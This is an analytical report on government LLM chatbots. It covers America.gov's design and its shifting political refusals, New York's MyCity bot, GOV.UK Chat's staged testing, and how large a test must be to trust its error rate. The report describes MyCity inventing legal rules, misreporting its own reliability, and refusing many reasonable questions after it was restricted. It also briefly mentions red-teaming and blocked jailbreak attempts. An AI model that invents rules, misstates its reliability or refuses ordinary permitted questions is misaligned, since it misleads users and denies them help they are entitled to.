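An LLM can fail in all these ways, but it removes the biggest problem with scripted chatbots, which is that people don't phrase their questions the way staff expect. The passport question covers three intents, but an LLM can treat it as one question. It can also handle "my passport ran out ages ago and I got married since", which shares few words with any official page. Oberoi gave renewing a passport as an example of what people might ask America.gov, and the site's reply included its sources.

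Follow-up questions matter even more for a rule with conditions. A visitor who reads that the passport must have been issued after they turned 16 can type "I think I was 15", and a good system will change its answer to no and explain how to apply in person. It might also ask for the visitor's age at issue before answering, since few people would know to mention it.

An LLM can also combine information from several agencies. Someone who changes their name has to tell both the State Department and the Social Security Administration, but may not think of Social Security. A scripted chatbot on the State Department's site is unlikely to mention it, because another agency handles it. One reply from America.gov could cover both and link to each agency's form. But covering more agencies adds more facts to get right. By the arithmetic above, a reply with six facts at the same rates would have only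 a 65% chance of containing no errors.

Supporting more languages also takes less work with an LLM. Emma's staff need a Spanish version of each answer they write, while an LLM can read an English page and reply in Spanish without a prior translation. This most helps people who would otherwise get nothing in their language. But if the source page exists only in English, they are also the least able to check the reply against it.

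### What is known about America.gov's system

The builders of America.gov have disclosed little about how it performs these steps. RAG is the most likely design because the answers link to official pages, but this is an inference. Gebbia claims that updates become available immediately, which could mean that the system searches live pages for each question or that it recopies pages very often.

It is also unclear how the site divides work between Gemini and Grok. One model might write answers while the other checks them, or the site might send some questions to each. NDS and GSA do not appear to have published how many passages the system retrieves, how it ranks them, what it does when they conflict or whether anything checks that a link supports the sentence it is attached to. An outsider could learn some of this by asking the same questions repeatedly with small changes, but only the operators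 can tell whether a particular wrong answer came from a bad page, a missed passage or the LLM's writing.

Google has talked more about scale than about design. *Google launches Gemini for government services as new 'agentic solution'* (Will, 2026) reports that Karen Dahut, Google's public sector chief, spoke at a company event in October of Gemini "help[ing] more than 100 million people" use public resources through America.gov. Kelly's announcement had used the 100 million figure on the day the site opened, so it is probably the number of people Google hopes to reach rather than a count of users.

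Will also reported that Google's agreement to supply Gemini to agencies for $0.47 each was due to expire on 15 November. It isn't clear whether America.gov depends on that agreement. If the supplier or model version changed, GSA would have to test the site again even if no agency had edited a page, because a different LLM can write a different answer from the same passages.

The best clue to how the system works is its response to "play Minecraft". Visitors who typed the phrase received a long rewrite of the poem that ends the video game, with "player" changed to "constituent". Pearl (2026), in *Trump's New America.gov Chatbot Seems to Drop Acid*, found that everyone he asked to try it got the same text, word for word, which is odd for an LLM. The site stores responses for two hours, which could make replies identical for a while. But an LLM would be unlikely to write a bureaucratic parody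 of that poem unprompted, so somebody probably wrote or saved the text in advance and linked it to the phrase.

Responses were not identically worded on every subject. Lotz (2026) reported in *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* that some people who asked about the 2020 election got answers and others got refusals. That would happen if operators changed a filter during the day, or if an LLM applied its instructions inconsistently.

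If the Minecraft reply is a script, America.gov already has a way to return fixed text when a visitor asks for something specific. It could use the same mechanism for the passport question. The State Department could approve one sentence with the current fee and another with the conditions for renewing by mail, and the LLM could write the rest of the reply around them. The department's staff would have to keep those sentences up to date, as Emma's staff do, but only for the few hundred facts that people ask about most and where a mistake would do the most harm.

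## New York City's MyCity chatbot and its unlawful advice

The best-documented failure of an official LLM chatbot happened in New York City. In October 2023 the city launched a chatbot for current and prospective business owners. It ran on Microsoft's Azure AI service and was part of MyCity, which Mayor Eric Adams had promised would be a single portal for city services. According to the Mayor's Office *Transcript* of the launch, MyCity's business site drew on more than 2,000 city web pages and would help small businesses "comply with code". Within six months, journalists found the bot advising businesses to break the law.

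Matthew Fraser, the city's technology chief, testified that more than 70% of calls to 311, the city's information line, need no action from any agency (citymeetings.nyc, *Commissioner discusses business portal and chatbot functionality*, 2024). This gave the city a sensible reason to try a chatbot, since callers with urgent problems would wait less if a bot answered the easy questions. Fraser called small business questions a first test in a "limited universe".

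### What The Markup asked, and what the law was

Reporters at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that covers technology, put questions to the bot that a landlord, employer or restaurant owner might ask. One was "are buildings required to accept section 8 vouchers?", which refers to a federal program that pays part of a poor tenant's rent. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law*, published on 29 March 2024, reported these answers:

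| Subject | The bot's answer | The law in New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Housing vouchers | Landlords need not accept them | Landlords may not discriminate by source of income, except in some small buildings where they or their family live |
| Lockouts | A landlord may lock out a tenant | Illegal once the tenant has lived there for 30 days |
| Rent | No limit on what a landlord may charge | Rent stabilization limits increases in nearly a million apartments |
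| Tips | Employers may take a share | Employers may not, though some can count tips toward the minimum wage |
| Cash | A restaurant may refuse it | Businesses have had to accept cash since November 2020 |
| Work schedules | No rules on telling staff about changes | Fast-food and retail employers must give advance notice |
| Funeral prices | A funeral home may conceal them | The Federal Trade Commission requires disclosure |

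Rosalind Black, a housing director at Legal Services NYC, got the chatbot's answers on lockouts and rent when she ran her own tests after The Markup showed her its results. The reporters found similar errors in other languages.

Nobody knows whether a business acted on any of this advice. In most of these cases, the person it could have harmed was not the user. A landlord who read that he could turn away voucher holders might have been satisfied with the answer, and the family he turned away would never have seen the bot or its feedback form.

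The bot also gave different answers to the same question. It once correctly told a Markup reporter that landlords had to accept vouchers, but when ten of the newsroom's staff then asked separately, it told all ten that landlords did not. If both answers had been equally likely, the chance of ten wrong answers in a row would have been about one in a thousand, so the wrong answer was probably more common. Quartz also asked about rental assistance and got the correct answer. An official who tried the question once before launch could also have gotten the correct answer.

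### The city keeps the bot online

Adams conceded that the bot was "wrong in some areas" but refused to take it down. He argued that it was a pilot and that new technology needs real use "to iron out the kinks". A spokesperson for the city's technology office told The Markup that the bot had already given thousands of people timely, accurate answers. In an interview for *New York City's AI chatbot* (Offenhartz, 2024), Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the mayor's approach "reckless and irresponsible".

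Adams was partly right, because no office can predict every way people will phrase their questions. But a city lawyer asked to list twenty things business owners get wrong would probably have included tips and housing vouchers.

Fraser gave the City Council a better defense that September. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Development process and upgrades of MyCity chatbot* (2024), his staff had looked up every time anyone asked the questions in the press reports, and errors outside the reported cases were "few and far in between". If so, the journalists' tests overstated how often ordinary users got unlawful advice. But the check covered only errors that somebody had already reported. Jennifer Gutiérrez, the council member questioning him, had just told him that the bot had still been giving inaccurate information the week before.

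The city first changed the warnings. The page began to call the bot "a beta product" and told visitors not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the bot whether it could be used for professional business advice and reported its reply in *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024): "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice."

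The answers improved slowly. Five days after the investigation came out, Offenhartz found the bot suggesting that an employer could fire a worker for complaining of sexual harassment or for refusing to cut their dreadlocks. It also said a restaurant could serve cheese bitten by a rat after assessing the damage and telling customers. A day later, Allen's *New York City defends AI chatbot that advised entrepreneurs to break laws* reported that the bot still told stores they could refuse cash and gave the minimum wage as $15 an hour, though it had risen to $16 in January. Entrepreneur tried the bot that Friday and found some answers corrected, but not those two.

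In the summer of 2024, the city replaced the bot's original model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with GPT-4. It also made the bot refuse questions outside its subject. In March 2025, the city expanded the bot's subject from business to city services in general, using articles written for 311.

### What the auditors found in 2025

The New York City Comptroller, who audits city agencies, tested the bot again for the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). By then, the published examples were mostly refusals of reasonable questions. The bot replied that it had no information when asked about business trash, then gave a detailed answer when asked the same question again. It failed to answer "Any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but answered when the same words ended in "5 year old kid". Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the result. The auditors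 pointed out that this inconsistency was hardest on people with learning disabilities or limited English.

The chatbot failed to answer 23 of 48 sampled questions that the technology office thought it should have answered. The stricter limits had probably led it to give unhelpful responses to some questions that it would otherwise have answered with unlawful advice. That is an improvement, but people still have to call 311 for those answers.

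The office disagreed with the audit. In its reply, which the New York City Comptroller printed in full, it claimed accuracy above 95%, almost no hallucinations and negative feedback on about 2.25% of responses. The auditors calculated 71% negative feedback. Both feedback figures seem to come from the same complaints. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 but rated only 70 of the replies, 50 of them with a thumbs down. Fifty is 71% of 70 and about 2.3% of 2,200. Neither percentage is an error rate, because annoyed people are more likely to leave a rating and misled people may not realize the answer was wrong.

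The accuracy figure was also too high. Accuracy in August was between 84.8% and 92.7% when the auditors divided by the number of questions people asked instead of the smaller number of recorded exchanges. The office had also left out replies that its own reviewers marked as having "Room for Improvement".

### The cost and the end

Zohran Mamdani became mayor on 1 January 2026, two days after the audit came out. Later that month, while explaining a $12 billion budget gap, he called the bot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported that building its foundations alone had cost nearly $600,000, and that nobody outside the city knew what it cost to maintain. A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen The Markup's earlier reporting and suggested cutting the bot to save money. By 4 February the city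 had taken it down and left a notice saying that the "beta test has ended".

If the summer of 2025 was typical, people asked about 1,100 questions a month, or some 30,000 over the bot's life. The bot therefore cost roughly $20 per question to build. This estimate is crude, since use may have been heavier at first, but it suggests that the bot did little to reduce demand on 311.

New York has been slow to set up stronger oversight. A 2025 law required the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess agencies' tools and handle complaints. The office was due by June 2026, and the budget included money for six employees. But City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign in July that the office existed.

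### Where the errors came from

Neither Microsoft nor City Hall answered Allen's questions about the cause, and the city has not published the passages the bot retrieved for any of the wrong answers. The bot started on GPT-3.5, its first source material was the city's business website, and it often gave answers without links. Any explanation of the errors beyond these facts is inference.

Gaps in the source pages probably explain several of the worst answers. Quartz found the correct rule on rental assistance on the city's website, but a collection built for shopkeepers may well have lacked pages on housing discrimination. The wording of the replies fits this explanation. The bot wrote that "there are no regulations" requiring businesses to accept cash, that there were "no restrictions" on rent, and that no rules covered schedule changes. A search may find nothing about a rule because the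 rule doesn't exist or because nobody collected the page. The bot seems to have treated an empty search as proof that there was no law, where a careful system would have replied that it had found nothing.

The model then had to fill the gap from its training data, which would have contained more national rules than local ones. In most of the United States, landlords may refuse housing vouchers and shops may refuse cash, so two of the bot's most notorious answers were roughly correct for most of the country, though not for New York City. Its answer about rat-bitten cheese is an even clearer case of invention, since it is unlikely that any city page supported it.

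Other errors seem to come from outdated information. The minimum wage was $15 when the bot launched, so the old figure could have come from a page that hadn't been updated or from the model's training. The bot also told Offenhartz that businesses could put out trash in black bags, about a month after the city began requiring all businesses to use bins with lids.

At an October 2024 hearing, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Council member Bottcher questions OTI about city's small business chatbot accuracy* (2024), the technology office's representative could not say what testing had been done before the chatbot's launch. A year later, the office gave the auditors a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which had too little detail to show whether anyone had looked for inaccurate answers. A founder of Nuvalence, a company that worked on the chatbot, recalled that the city's small business commissioner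 always asked "How do we get to yes?" Lawyers may have reviewed the chatbot's answers, but if they did, they either overlooked basic legal rules or failed to stop the launch.

The delay in correcting the chatbot after the investigation is harder to excuse. Adams said he had given his staff "the whole story" and told them to fix the problems, yet the chatbot's answer about cash was still wrong seven days after publication. Staff could have corrected a scripted chatbot's answer in minutes. Either they had no quick way to override a particular answer in MyCity, or nobody thought the correction was urgent.

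### A court that delayed its chatbot

Alaska's court system was more cautious with AVA, its probate assistant for people settling a dead relative's estate. NBC News reported in *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot* (2026) that the project was planned for three months but had taken well over a year. The designers limited AVA to the courts' own probate documents, but in testing it still suggested that users seek legal help through the alumni network of an Alaska law school, even though the state has no law school. Limiting the model to a narrow set of good sources therefore didn't stop it from inventing things, but the staff found this error before the public did.

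The team first wrote 91 test questions, then cut them to 16 because checking the answers took too much staff time. Running 20 questions through AVA could cost as little as 11 cents, so the main expense of such a chatbot for a court or a city is paying people who can tell whether its answers are right.

### Would the same thing happen at America.gov?

America.gov should avoid many of MyCity's errors because its models are about three years newer than GPT-3.5 and far better at following instructions and flagging when a source is missing. Its answers also come with links, which MyCity's often lacked, so a careful landlord could at least check the advice.

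However, a link helps only if it leads to the right government's page, and most of America.gov's sources are federal. If a New York landlord asks whether he must accept Section 8 vouchers, America.gov could accurately summarize and link to a federal page, yet still give the same unlawful "no" that MyCity gave, because federal law does not generally require landlords to accept them. An employer who asks about the minimum wage might get the federal $7.25 instead of New York City's $17. A good system would ask where the user is or warn that state and city law may be stricter. Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of whether America.gov does either.

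Refusing to give legal advice would not reliably solve this problem. Most of The Markup's questions ask what a rule is, and explaining rules is a large part of a government website's purpose. A filter strict enough to block the question about tips would also block a waiter asking about his rights. America.gov's refusals have also been inconsistent. Lotz found that users got conflicting replies about the 6 January 2021 attack on the Capitol, as they did about the 2020 election.

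America.gov's range of subjects makes it much harder to review. New York's lawyers could have tested MyCity on the main rules for small businesses in a week or two, but no single office knows the rules behind 29,000 websites. Agencies would have to write and grade questions on their own programs, and neither the NDS nor GSA has said publicly whether any did so before the launch.

Errors also affect more people when a chatbot has more users. At 95% accuracy, the MyCity bot would have given about 55 bad answers a month. If each of the 100 million people Google hopes to reach asked America.gov one question, 99% accuracy would still leave a million bad answers. Heavy use would help expose common mistakes, because complaints would arrive within hours, but only about mistakes that users can recognize. The landlord who wanted to refuse a voucher, for example, would probably be happy with his answer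 and not report it.

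## Testing a government chatbot before and after release

GDS built a first prototype of GOV.UK Chat in July 2023, tested it with growing groups of invited users, and opened it to the public in spring 2026. The NDS opened America.gov to everyone on a single day that September. Because both chatbots answer questions from official pages, the British trials suggest what the NDS could have learned by testing before launch, and the drawbacks of delaying release.

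### The 2023 trial

The Government Digital Service (GDS) ran its first experiment in five phases of a couple of weeks each, according to its report *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). The first three phases were internal and included "red teaming", in which colleagues from across government tried to make the chatbot misbehave. A dozen users tried it in the fourth phase, and GDS invited 1,000 people to the fifth. *Experimenting with how generative AI could help GOV.UK users* (GDS, 2024) dates those invitations to late 2023.

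In a follow-up survey with 157 responses, nearly 70% of respondents found the answers useful and just under 65% were satisfied. Experts graded a sample of answers for accuracy and completeness, and GDS concluded the answers were not accurate enough for GOV.UK. The chatbot hallucinated in a few cases, mostly when the question was ambiguous or inappropriate. It also failed on some questions because the relevant page was too long for the software to pass to the LLM.

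GDS also found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted the GOV.UK name. A warning label does little to make these users more cautious.

This trial used OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the same model behind the MyCity chatbot that New York City released to the public that autumn. GDS kept its chatbot private and went back to work on it. The two systems used different source pages, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a trial with 1,000 invited people was enough for GDS to learn that a chatbot built on this model wasn't ready.

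The survey can't show whether the chatbot was better than what GOV.UK already had. When a reader asked whether people were more satisfied with ordinary search, GDS replied that it had not directly compared the two because its existing measures of search weren't suited to it.

### What GDS measured and what it changed

*Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) lists the six criteria that GDS then settled on. An answer should stick to the retrieved GOV.UK text, address the question, be factually correct and include all the necessary details. The system should also be consistent and not embarrass the government. Each change had to improve the system on at least one criterion without making it worse on another.

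Accuracy and completeness need separate scores, because "Yes, $130" can be an accurate reply to the passport question without mentioning the document required for the name change.

The team checked answers in three ways. Automated tests ran the chatbot on questions with known answers, and another LLM did some of the grading. Experts from GDS and other departments read logs of conversations. Once the chatbot was in use, software flagged possible problems for a person to review. An LLM grader costs little enough to run after every small change, but it may miss the same subtle errors as the LLM it is grading. The experts' reviews are therefore important even though they cover few conversations.

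These are the main weaknesses that GDS worked on:

| Weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Long pages did not fit into the LLM's prompt | Split pages into sections and kept the headings above them |
| Similar wording alone could favor an old or minor page | Gave more weight to current pages and authoritative document types |
| Ambiguous questions got no answer | Let the chatbot ask a clarifying question |
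| People asked for advice or just said hello | Had the LLM sort messages and choose a suitable kind of reply |
| GOV.UK covered only part of a question | Allowed partial answers that point to the nearest guidance |
| Some questions or answers were unsafe | Added one guardrail before the LLM writes and another after |

GDS also moved from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's Claude models. Its evaluation helped with that choice too, because the team could run the same questions through several LLMs and compare their scores.

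GDS's rule against making fixes for particular questions is more debatable. GOV.UK Chat covers hundreds of thousands of pages, so the team requires every improvement to work across the whole site. This keeps the software manageable. But if the chatbot gives a wrong tax threshold one morning, people asking about it that afternoon need that answer corrected, and a general improvement to retrieval may take weeks.

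### The pilots of 2024 and 2025

GDS began a pilot on the web in November 2024, with links from 30 of GOV.UK's business pages. A smaller pilot followed in 2025 inside the GOV.UK app, a phone app that puts government services and information in one place. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) gives the methods in unusual detail:

| | Web pilot | App pilot |
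|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670, in four weeks |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 | Answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |
| Watching people use it | 99 remote tests, each with five timed tasks; 15 people kept diaries for a week | 12 people observed; 144 compared answer speeds |

Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. Assessors passed an answer only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many failed answers dealt with only part of a question, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that one answer in ten was false.

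The chatbot also failed to answer some questions that it should have been able to. It answered 88% of those within its scope. If the accuracy score covers only the questions it answered, then

0.88 × 0.90 ≈ 0.79,

so about 79% of reasonable questions got an accurate answer, 9% got an inaccurate one and 12% got none. Someone in the last group loses perhaps half a minute and then searches the site, while someone in the middle group may act on the reply.

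Of the 45 app users who answered the survey, 33 (73%) found the chatbot useful and 29 (64%) were satisfied with it. Allowing for chance, the true figures could be from about 59% to 84% for usefulness and from about 50% to 77% for satisfaction.

These scores are almost the same as those from 2023, when GDS judged the answers too inaccurate to release. This is probably because people can't tell whether an answer is right, so they rate it by whether it is clear and quick. If so, a chatbot's operators can't rely on satisfaction scores instead of checking the answers. Satisfaction may also have risen somewhat without showing in the second survey, which was tiny and covered a different group.

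The evidence that the chatbot saves time is also weaker than it appears. Participants reported that it saved them time and, in some cases, a phone call. GDS gave 99 people timed tasks but does not report how long the same tasks took with ordinary search.

GDS counted 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or trick it into an inappropriate or harmful response, and reported that its guardrails stopped all of them. This is a good result, but the count might leave out successful attempts that went unnoticed.

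The guardrails make GOV.UK Chat slower. An answer took 10.7 seconds on average, and satisfaction rose when GDS simulated faster replies. Consumer chatbots show their text as they write it. GOV.UK Chat can't do this unless GDS redesigns the second guardrail, which checks the answer before the user sees any of it.

### Release in the GOV.UK app

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, tried the chatbot before launch. GDS started a soft launch in the app in March 2026, and the government announced the chatbot publicly in May. Horton (2026) reported in *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* that by then more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, most often about tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

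The chatbot continued to make errors. Dan Neidle, a tax lawyer who runs the think tank Tax Policy Associates, told *The Times* that it gave misleading answers on capital gains tax and on who earns too much to get tax-free childcare. Mistakes about the childcare limit matter because a parent who expects to earn even slightly more than £100,000 in the tax year loses the entire benefit, which can be worth £2,000 a year per child.

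Neidle's examples are compatible with GDS's 90% figure, which is an average over all topics. Suppose a quarter of questions concern tax, and the chatbot gets 81% of those right and 93% of the rest. The average is still 90%, but almost one in five tax answers is wrong. Tax is one of the subjects people ask about most, so GDS could help by publishing a score for each topic.

At the rates GDS measured, at most about 1,300 of those first 15,000 questions would have gotten an inaccurate answer. The number would be far larger with GOV.UK's normal traffic. GDS has kept the audience small by leaving the chatbot off the website. The public can use it only through the app, according to the transparency record from DSIT, GDS's parent department. In March, GDS planned to start testing how to add it to the website later in 2026. GDS is also experimenting with AI that completes tasks for people.

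### America.gov's open release

GSA and the NDS do not appear to have published any test of America.gov from before its launch. They may well have tested it, since few teams would launch a chatbot at a presidential event without trying it first. But the public has no accuracy score to compare with GDS's 90% and no description of any test questions.

The NDS already had some warning about open releases. Earlier in 2026 it built RealFood.gov, a nutrition website for the Department of Health and Human Services, with a box inviting visitors to ask AI about food. 404 Media's *RFK Jr's Nutrition Chatbot Recommends Best Foods to Insert Into Your Rectum* found that the box sent them to Grok. Besides giving the advice in that headline, the chatbot named the most nutritious part of the human body to eat. The site first named Grok but changed the wording to "AI" after a reporter asked about the arrangement,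 according to IBTimes UK's *RFK Junior Under Fire After MAHA AI Chatbot Suggests Best Food Options*.

Pranks like these suggest that nobody had red teamed the site even briefly, because they are among the first things a tester would try. They reveal little about how well it answered people planning a week's meals. America.gov, which used official sources and refused some requests, was a more careful product.

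Outsiders began testing America.gov as soon as it opened. The most substantial published test is by Gounder, an internist and epidemiologist who reports for CBS News. She asked 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects, and got a mix of right and wrong answers. On the day the site opened, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a conference that AI could give patients "a second opinion" better informed than any doctor in the country. America.gov's health answers cite agencies that Kennedy runs, including the CDC.

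Gounder's test used a stricter standard than GDS's. GDS's assessors check facts against GOV.UK, so an answer that repeats an outdated page passes, whereas a doctor checks an answer against the medical evidence. If a chatbot accurately summarized the CDC's revised page on autism and vaccines, assessors using GDS's method would mark the answer correct, but a doctor would mark it wrong. Neidle similarly checked GOV.UK Chat's answers against tax law. A government needs both checks to tell whether the chatbot team must fix the chatbot or the agency must correct its page.

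A day after the launch, TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government* called the site useful, but its reviewer was not sure he trusted its direction. He pointed out that handling passports and Medicare will require much more trust than answering questions. His trial gives a reasonable first impression, but it can't establish an error rate.

As of early December, nobody appears to have published an audit of America.gov's answers about benefits. This gap is serious because a wrong income limit can cost a family more than most other mistakes the site could make.

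### What 37 questions can show

Some arithmetic shows how much reassurance a test of this size could give at best. Suppose a chatbot answers wrongly with probability p. The chance that it gets n independent questions all right is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean run became surprising, meaning that it would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

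p ≈ 3/n.

By the "rule of three", even if all 37 of Gounder's questions had gotten correct answers, the true error rate could still have been as high as 3/37, or about 8%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 answers with no errors, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

Small tests are also likely to miss rare faults. If a chatbot gets one answer in a hundred wrong, a test of 37 questions has about a 69% chance (0.99³⁷) of finding no wrong answers.

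The rule works only if the questions are a fair sample of what people ask. Gounder chose subjects in her own field, including some on which the government's position has recently been disputed. Choosing questions this way helps to find errors, but it is a poor way to estimate how common they are, and the results tell us almost nothing about how the chatbot handles questions on passports. The Markup's questions to MyCity have the same limitation.

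The questions also need to be independent. Ten questions about vaccines may all lead the software to the same CDC page, and if that page is wrong, all ten answers will be wrong together. If 37 questions drew on only eight pages, and the errors came from the pages, the test would be closer to one with eight questions. After a clean run of eight, the true error rate could still be about 31%. (The shortcut 3/n gives 37.5%, because it is less exact for small numbers.)

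Finally, a chatbot may not answer the same question the same way twice. If it gets a question wrong one time in five, a tester who asks once has an 80% chance of seeing a correct answer. Asking five times cuts the chance of missing the fault to about 33%, if each attempt produces a new answer. America.gov stores responses for a while, so a tester who types identical words five times in a row could be reading the same answer each time. Rewording the question or spreading the attempts over a day would be better.

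Operators can also change the system during a test. America.gov began refusing political questions within about two days of its launch, according to The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026). Any score should include the date of the test, and preferably the version of the model and its instructions.

A useful audit would not cost much. Agencies could draw 1,000 questions at random from their call center records, remove personal details, enter them into America.gov and have their own staff grade the answers. At 15 minutes per answer, grading would take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one person. If 5% of the answers were wrong, the margin of error would be about 1.4 percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether a later version is much better or worse.

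### Benchmarks of public-service answers

Researchers can avoid small samples by having software write the questions. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit that works on data and public policy, did this to build CitizenQuery-UK, a benchmark of 22,066 questions and answers, all based on text from GOV.UK. One example, about the UK's main benefit for people on low incomes, is "How do I apply for Universal Credit?"

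*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) describes its dataset as the first benchmark for questions of this kind, designed to measure how accurately LLMs recall government policy and how they differ from one another. It grew out of a smaller set of about 7,500 pairs that Majithia, Shinde and colleagues presented in *OpenGovCorpus*. Open-weight models (which anyone can download), OpenAI's GPT models and people all scored the answers in that earlier version. The human scores make it possible to check whether the AI graders can be trusted with the thousands of answers that nobody has time to read.

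The Open Data Institute found that popular LLMs could not provide reliable information on health, taxes and benefits, as Computer Weekly reported in *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. The institute also warned that the harm from such errors could be severe and "likely invisible".

The results apply more to general chatbots than to GOV.UK Chat or America.gov, because recalling a benefit rule from training is harder than answering from an official page in the prompt. GDS reports that GOV.UK Chat scores higher on government questions than widely used consumer assistants. This difference makes the claim plausible, although GDS tested its own product.

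With more than 22,000 questions and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error would be only about 0.4 percentage points. But a large sample doesn't make the questions realistic. Software that writes a question from a page tends to produce one that the page answers, in similar words. Real people sometimes mention three problems at once, leave out their age or ask about a benefit that ended years ago. In GDS's app pilot, people asked 2,670 questions and the team reviewed answers to 1,338 that were within scope. If those were all of the in-scope questions, about half of what people asked was outside the chatbot's scope, and a benchmark built from official pages would leave out such questions.

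An American version would still be worth having, provided it covered state and local rules as well as federal ones.

### What federal rules require

The US government has rules on testing AI, but they may not cover a chatbot that only gives information. OMB's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which it defines as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. The definition covers access to government services, among other areas.

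Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it has to:

- test the system in conditions that reflect real use and plan for the risks it finds;
- write an impact assessment covering the purpose, the quality of the data, the likely effects on the public and the costs, with a review by somebody independent.

Once the AI is in use, the agency has to monitor it, train the staff who work with it and make sure people can step in. The agency also has to ask users and the public for feedback and, where appropriate, offer human review or an appeal to people the AI harms. Agencies had a year to comply, and they must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the requirements unless their chief AI officer grants a waiver. They still have to test a model when the supplier keeps its inner workings secret. In that case, the memo directs them to send the model questions and study the answers, as Gounder did from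 outside.

The memo also exempts pilots that are limited in scale and duration and, where possible, let people choose whether to take part. This exemption would have suited GOV.UK Chat's invited trials, but not a website that opens to the whole country with no end date.

GSA does not appear to have said whether it classed America.gov as high-impact. It has a decent argument against that classification, since the agencies, not the chatbot, decide on applications. Under that reading, however, a chatbot could wrongly persuade ten thousand people not to apply without having to go through any of these steps, all of which are required for an AI system that rejects a few hundred applications.

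GSA will find it harder to call America.gov's output mere information if the site starts filling in applications or telling signed-in people what they qualify for. M-25-21 presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used for decisions on requests for critical federal services and benefits. OMB's memo on carrying out the America.gov order, due by 28 December, could settle the question by requiring the tests whether or not the use is labeled high-impact.

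### The price of waiting

GDS's caution had a real downside. About 32 months passed between the first prototype and the soft launch, and in that time the two public pilots answered some 26,500 questions. Horton cites official figures showing that some British government call centers handle around 100,000 calls a day, and internal research suggested that the chatbot could deal with up to half of routine inquiries. Even if the real share is a tenth of that, the delay meant that many people waited on the phone for answers the chatbot could have given them.

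While GDS kept GOV.UK Chat private, many people asked ChatGPT or another consumer assistant about their taxes. If GOV.UK Chat was more accurate than those assistants, as GDS maintains, then from some point in 2025 keeping it private probably led to more wrong answers than releasing it would have.

New York's experience doesn't strongly support the usual argument for an open release, that operators learn faster from it. By a rough estimate, MyCity received 30,000 questions over its life, about as many as GDS's pilots, but journalists and auditors had to find many of its faults. GDS learned more because its staff read and scored thousands of the answers.

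America.gov may have trouble doing the same. If the site keeps no more than its privacy notice describes, GSA can't review past conversations for the chatbot's errors. It has visitors' ratings, but in New York, ratings were a poor guide to errors. The policy is good for privacy, but it keeps GSA from learning much of what an open release is supposed to teach. GSA could ask visitors for permission to keep a small sample of conversations with personal details removed.

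A staged release can take less than three years. GDS's app pilot lasted four weeks, and GDS spent most of its 32 months rebuilding the system and waiting for better models, which the NDS could buy in 2026. The NDS could have tested America.gov with 10,000 USA.gov visitors in August and still launched it the same autumn. At the rate of GDS's web pilot, those visitors would have asked about 23,500 questions, enough for a fault affecting one answer in a thousand to appear more than 20 times.

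## Who decides what the chatbot will say

On the morning America.gov opened, reporters from the Associated Press (AP) asked its chatbot about several subjects on which Trump disputes the official record. Their report ran as ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026). The chatbot gave these answers:

- **The 2020 election:** Official sources do not show that widespread fraud changed the outcome, though isolated election crimes did occur.
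- **A third term for Trump:** The 22nd Amendment says nobody may be elected president more than twice, and voters have already elected him twice.
- **The Pentagon:** It is the headquarters of the Department of Defense, the name Trump has replaced.
- **Climate change:** Recent warming comes largely from human greenhouse-gas emissions.

While Trump was still speaking at the launch event, the reporters asked about the election again. This time the chatbot replied that it couldn't answer "political questions". It gave the same response when they asked whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies. The report mentions no refusals about the third term, the Pentagon or the climate.

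### Two days of changing answers

Other journalists tried similar questions. Katz (2026) reports in *Trump’s New AI Website Says Biden Won 2020 Election* that the chatbot's first answer on who won in 2020 cited the National Archives' electoral count. In *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) asked about grocery prices, which Trump says have come "way down". CNN's fact-checker Daniel Dale repeated his questions on the second day, according to Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026). Lotz, at Axios, compared the replies she received with those her colleagues received around the country.

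| When | Subject | Response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 29 September, morning | 2020 election | Biden won, 306 to 232 | Katz |
| Tuesday morning | Grocery prices | Not sharply down since January 2025 | Legum |
| During the launch event | 2020 election, Trump's impeachments and convictions | Refused | ABC News |
| Tuesday afternoon | Grocery prices | Refused | Legum |
| Tuesday evening | Similar questions | Answered | Legum |
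| Wednesday, about 9:15 a.m. | 2020 election, 6 January attack, Barack Obama's birthplace | Refused | Lotz |
| Wednesday | 2020 election, asked from Arkansas | Biden won | Lotz |
| Wednesday morning | 2020 election, inflation | Refused | Raw Story |
| Wednesday | 2020 election | Refused | The Straits Times |
| Wednesday | Inflation | Answered | The Straits Times |
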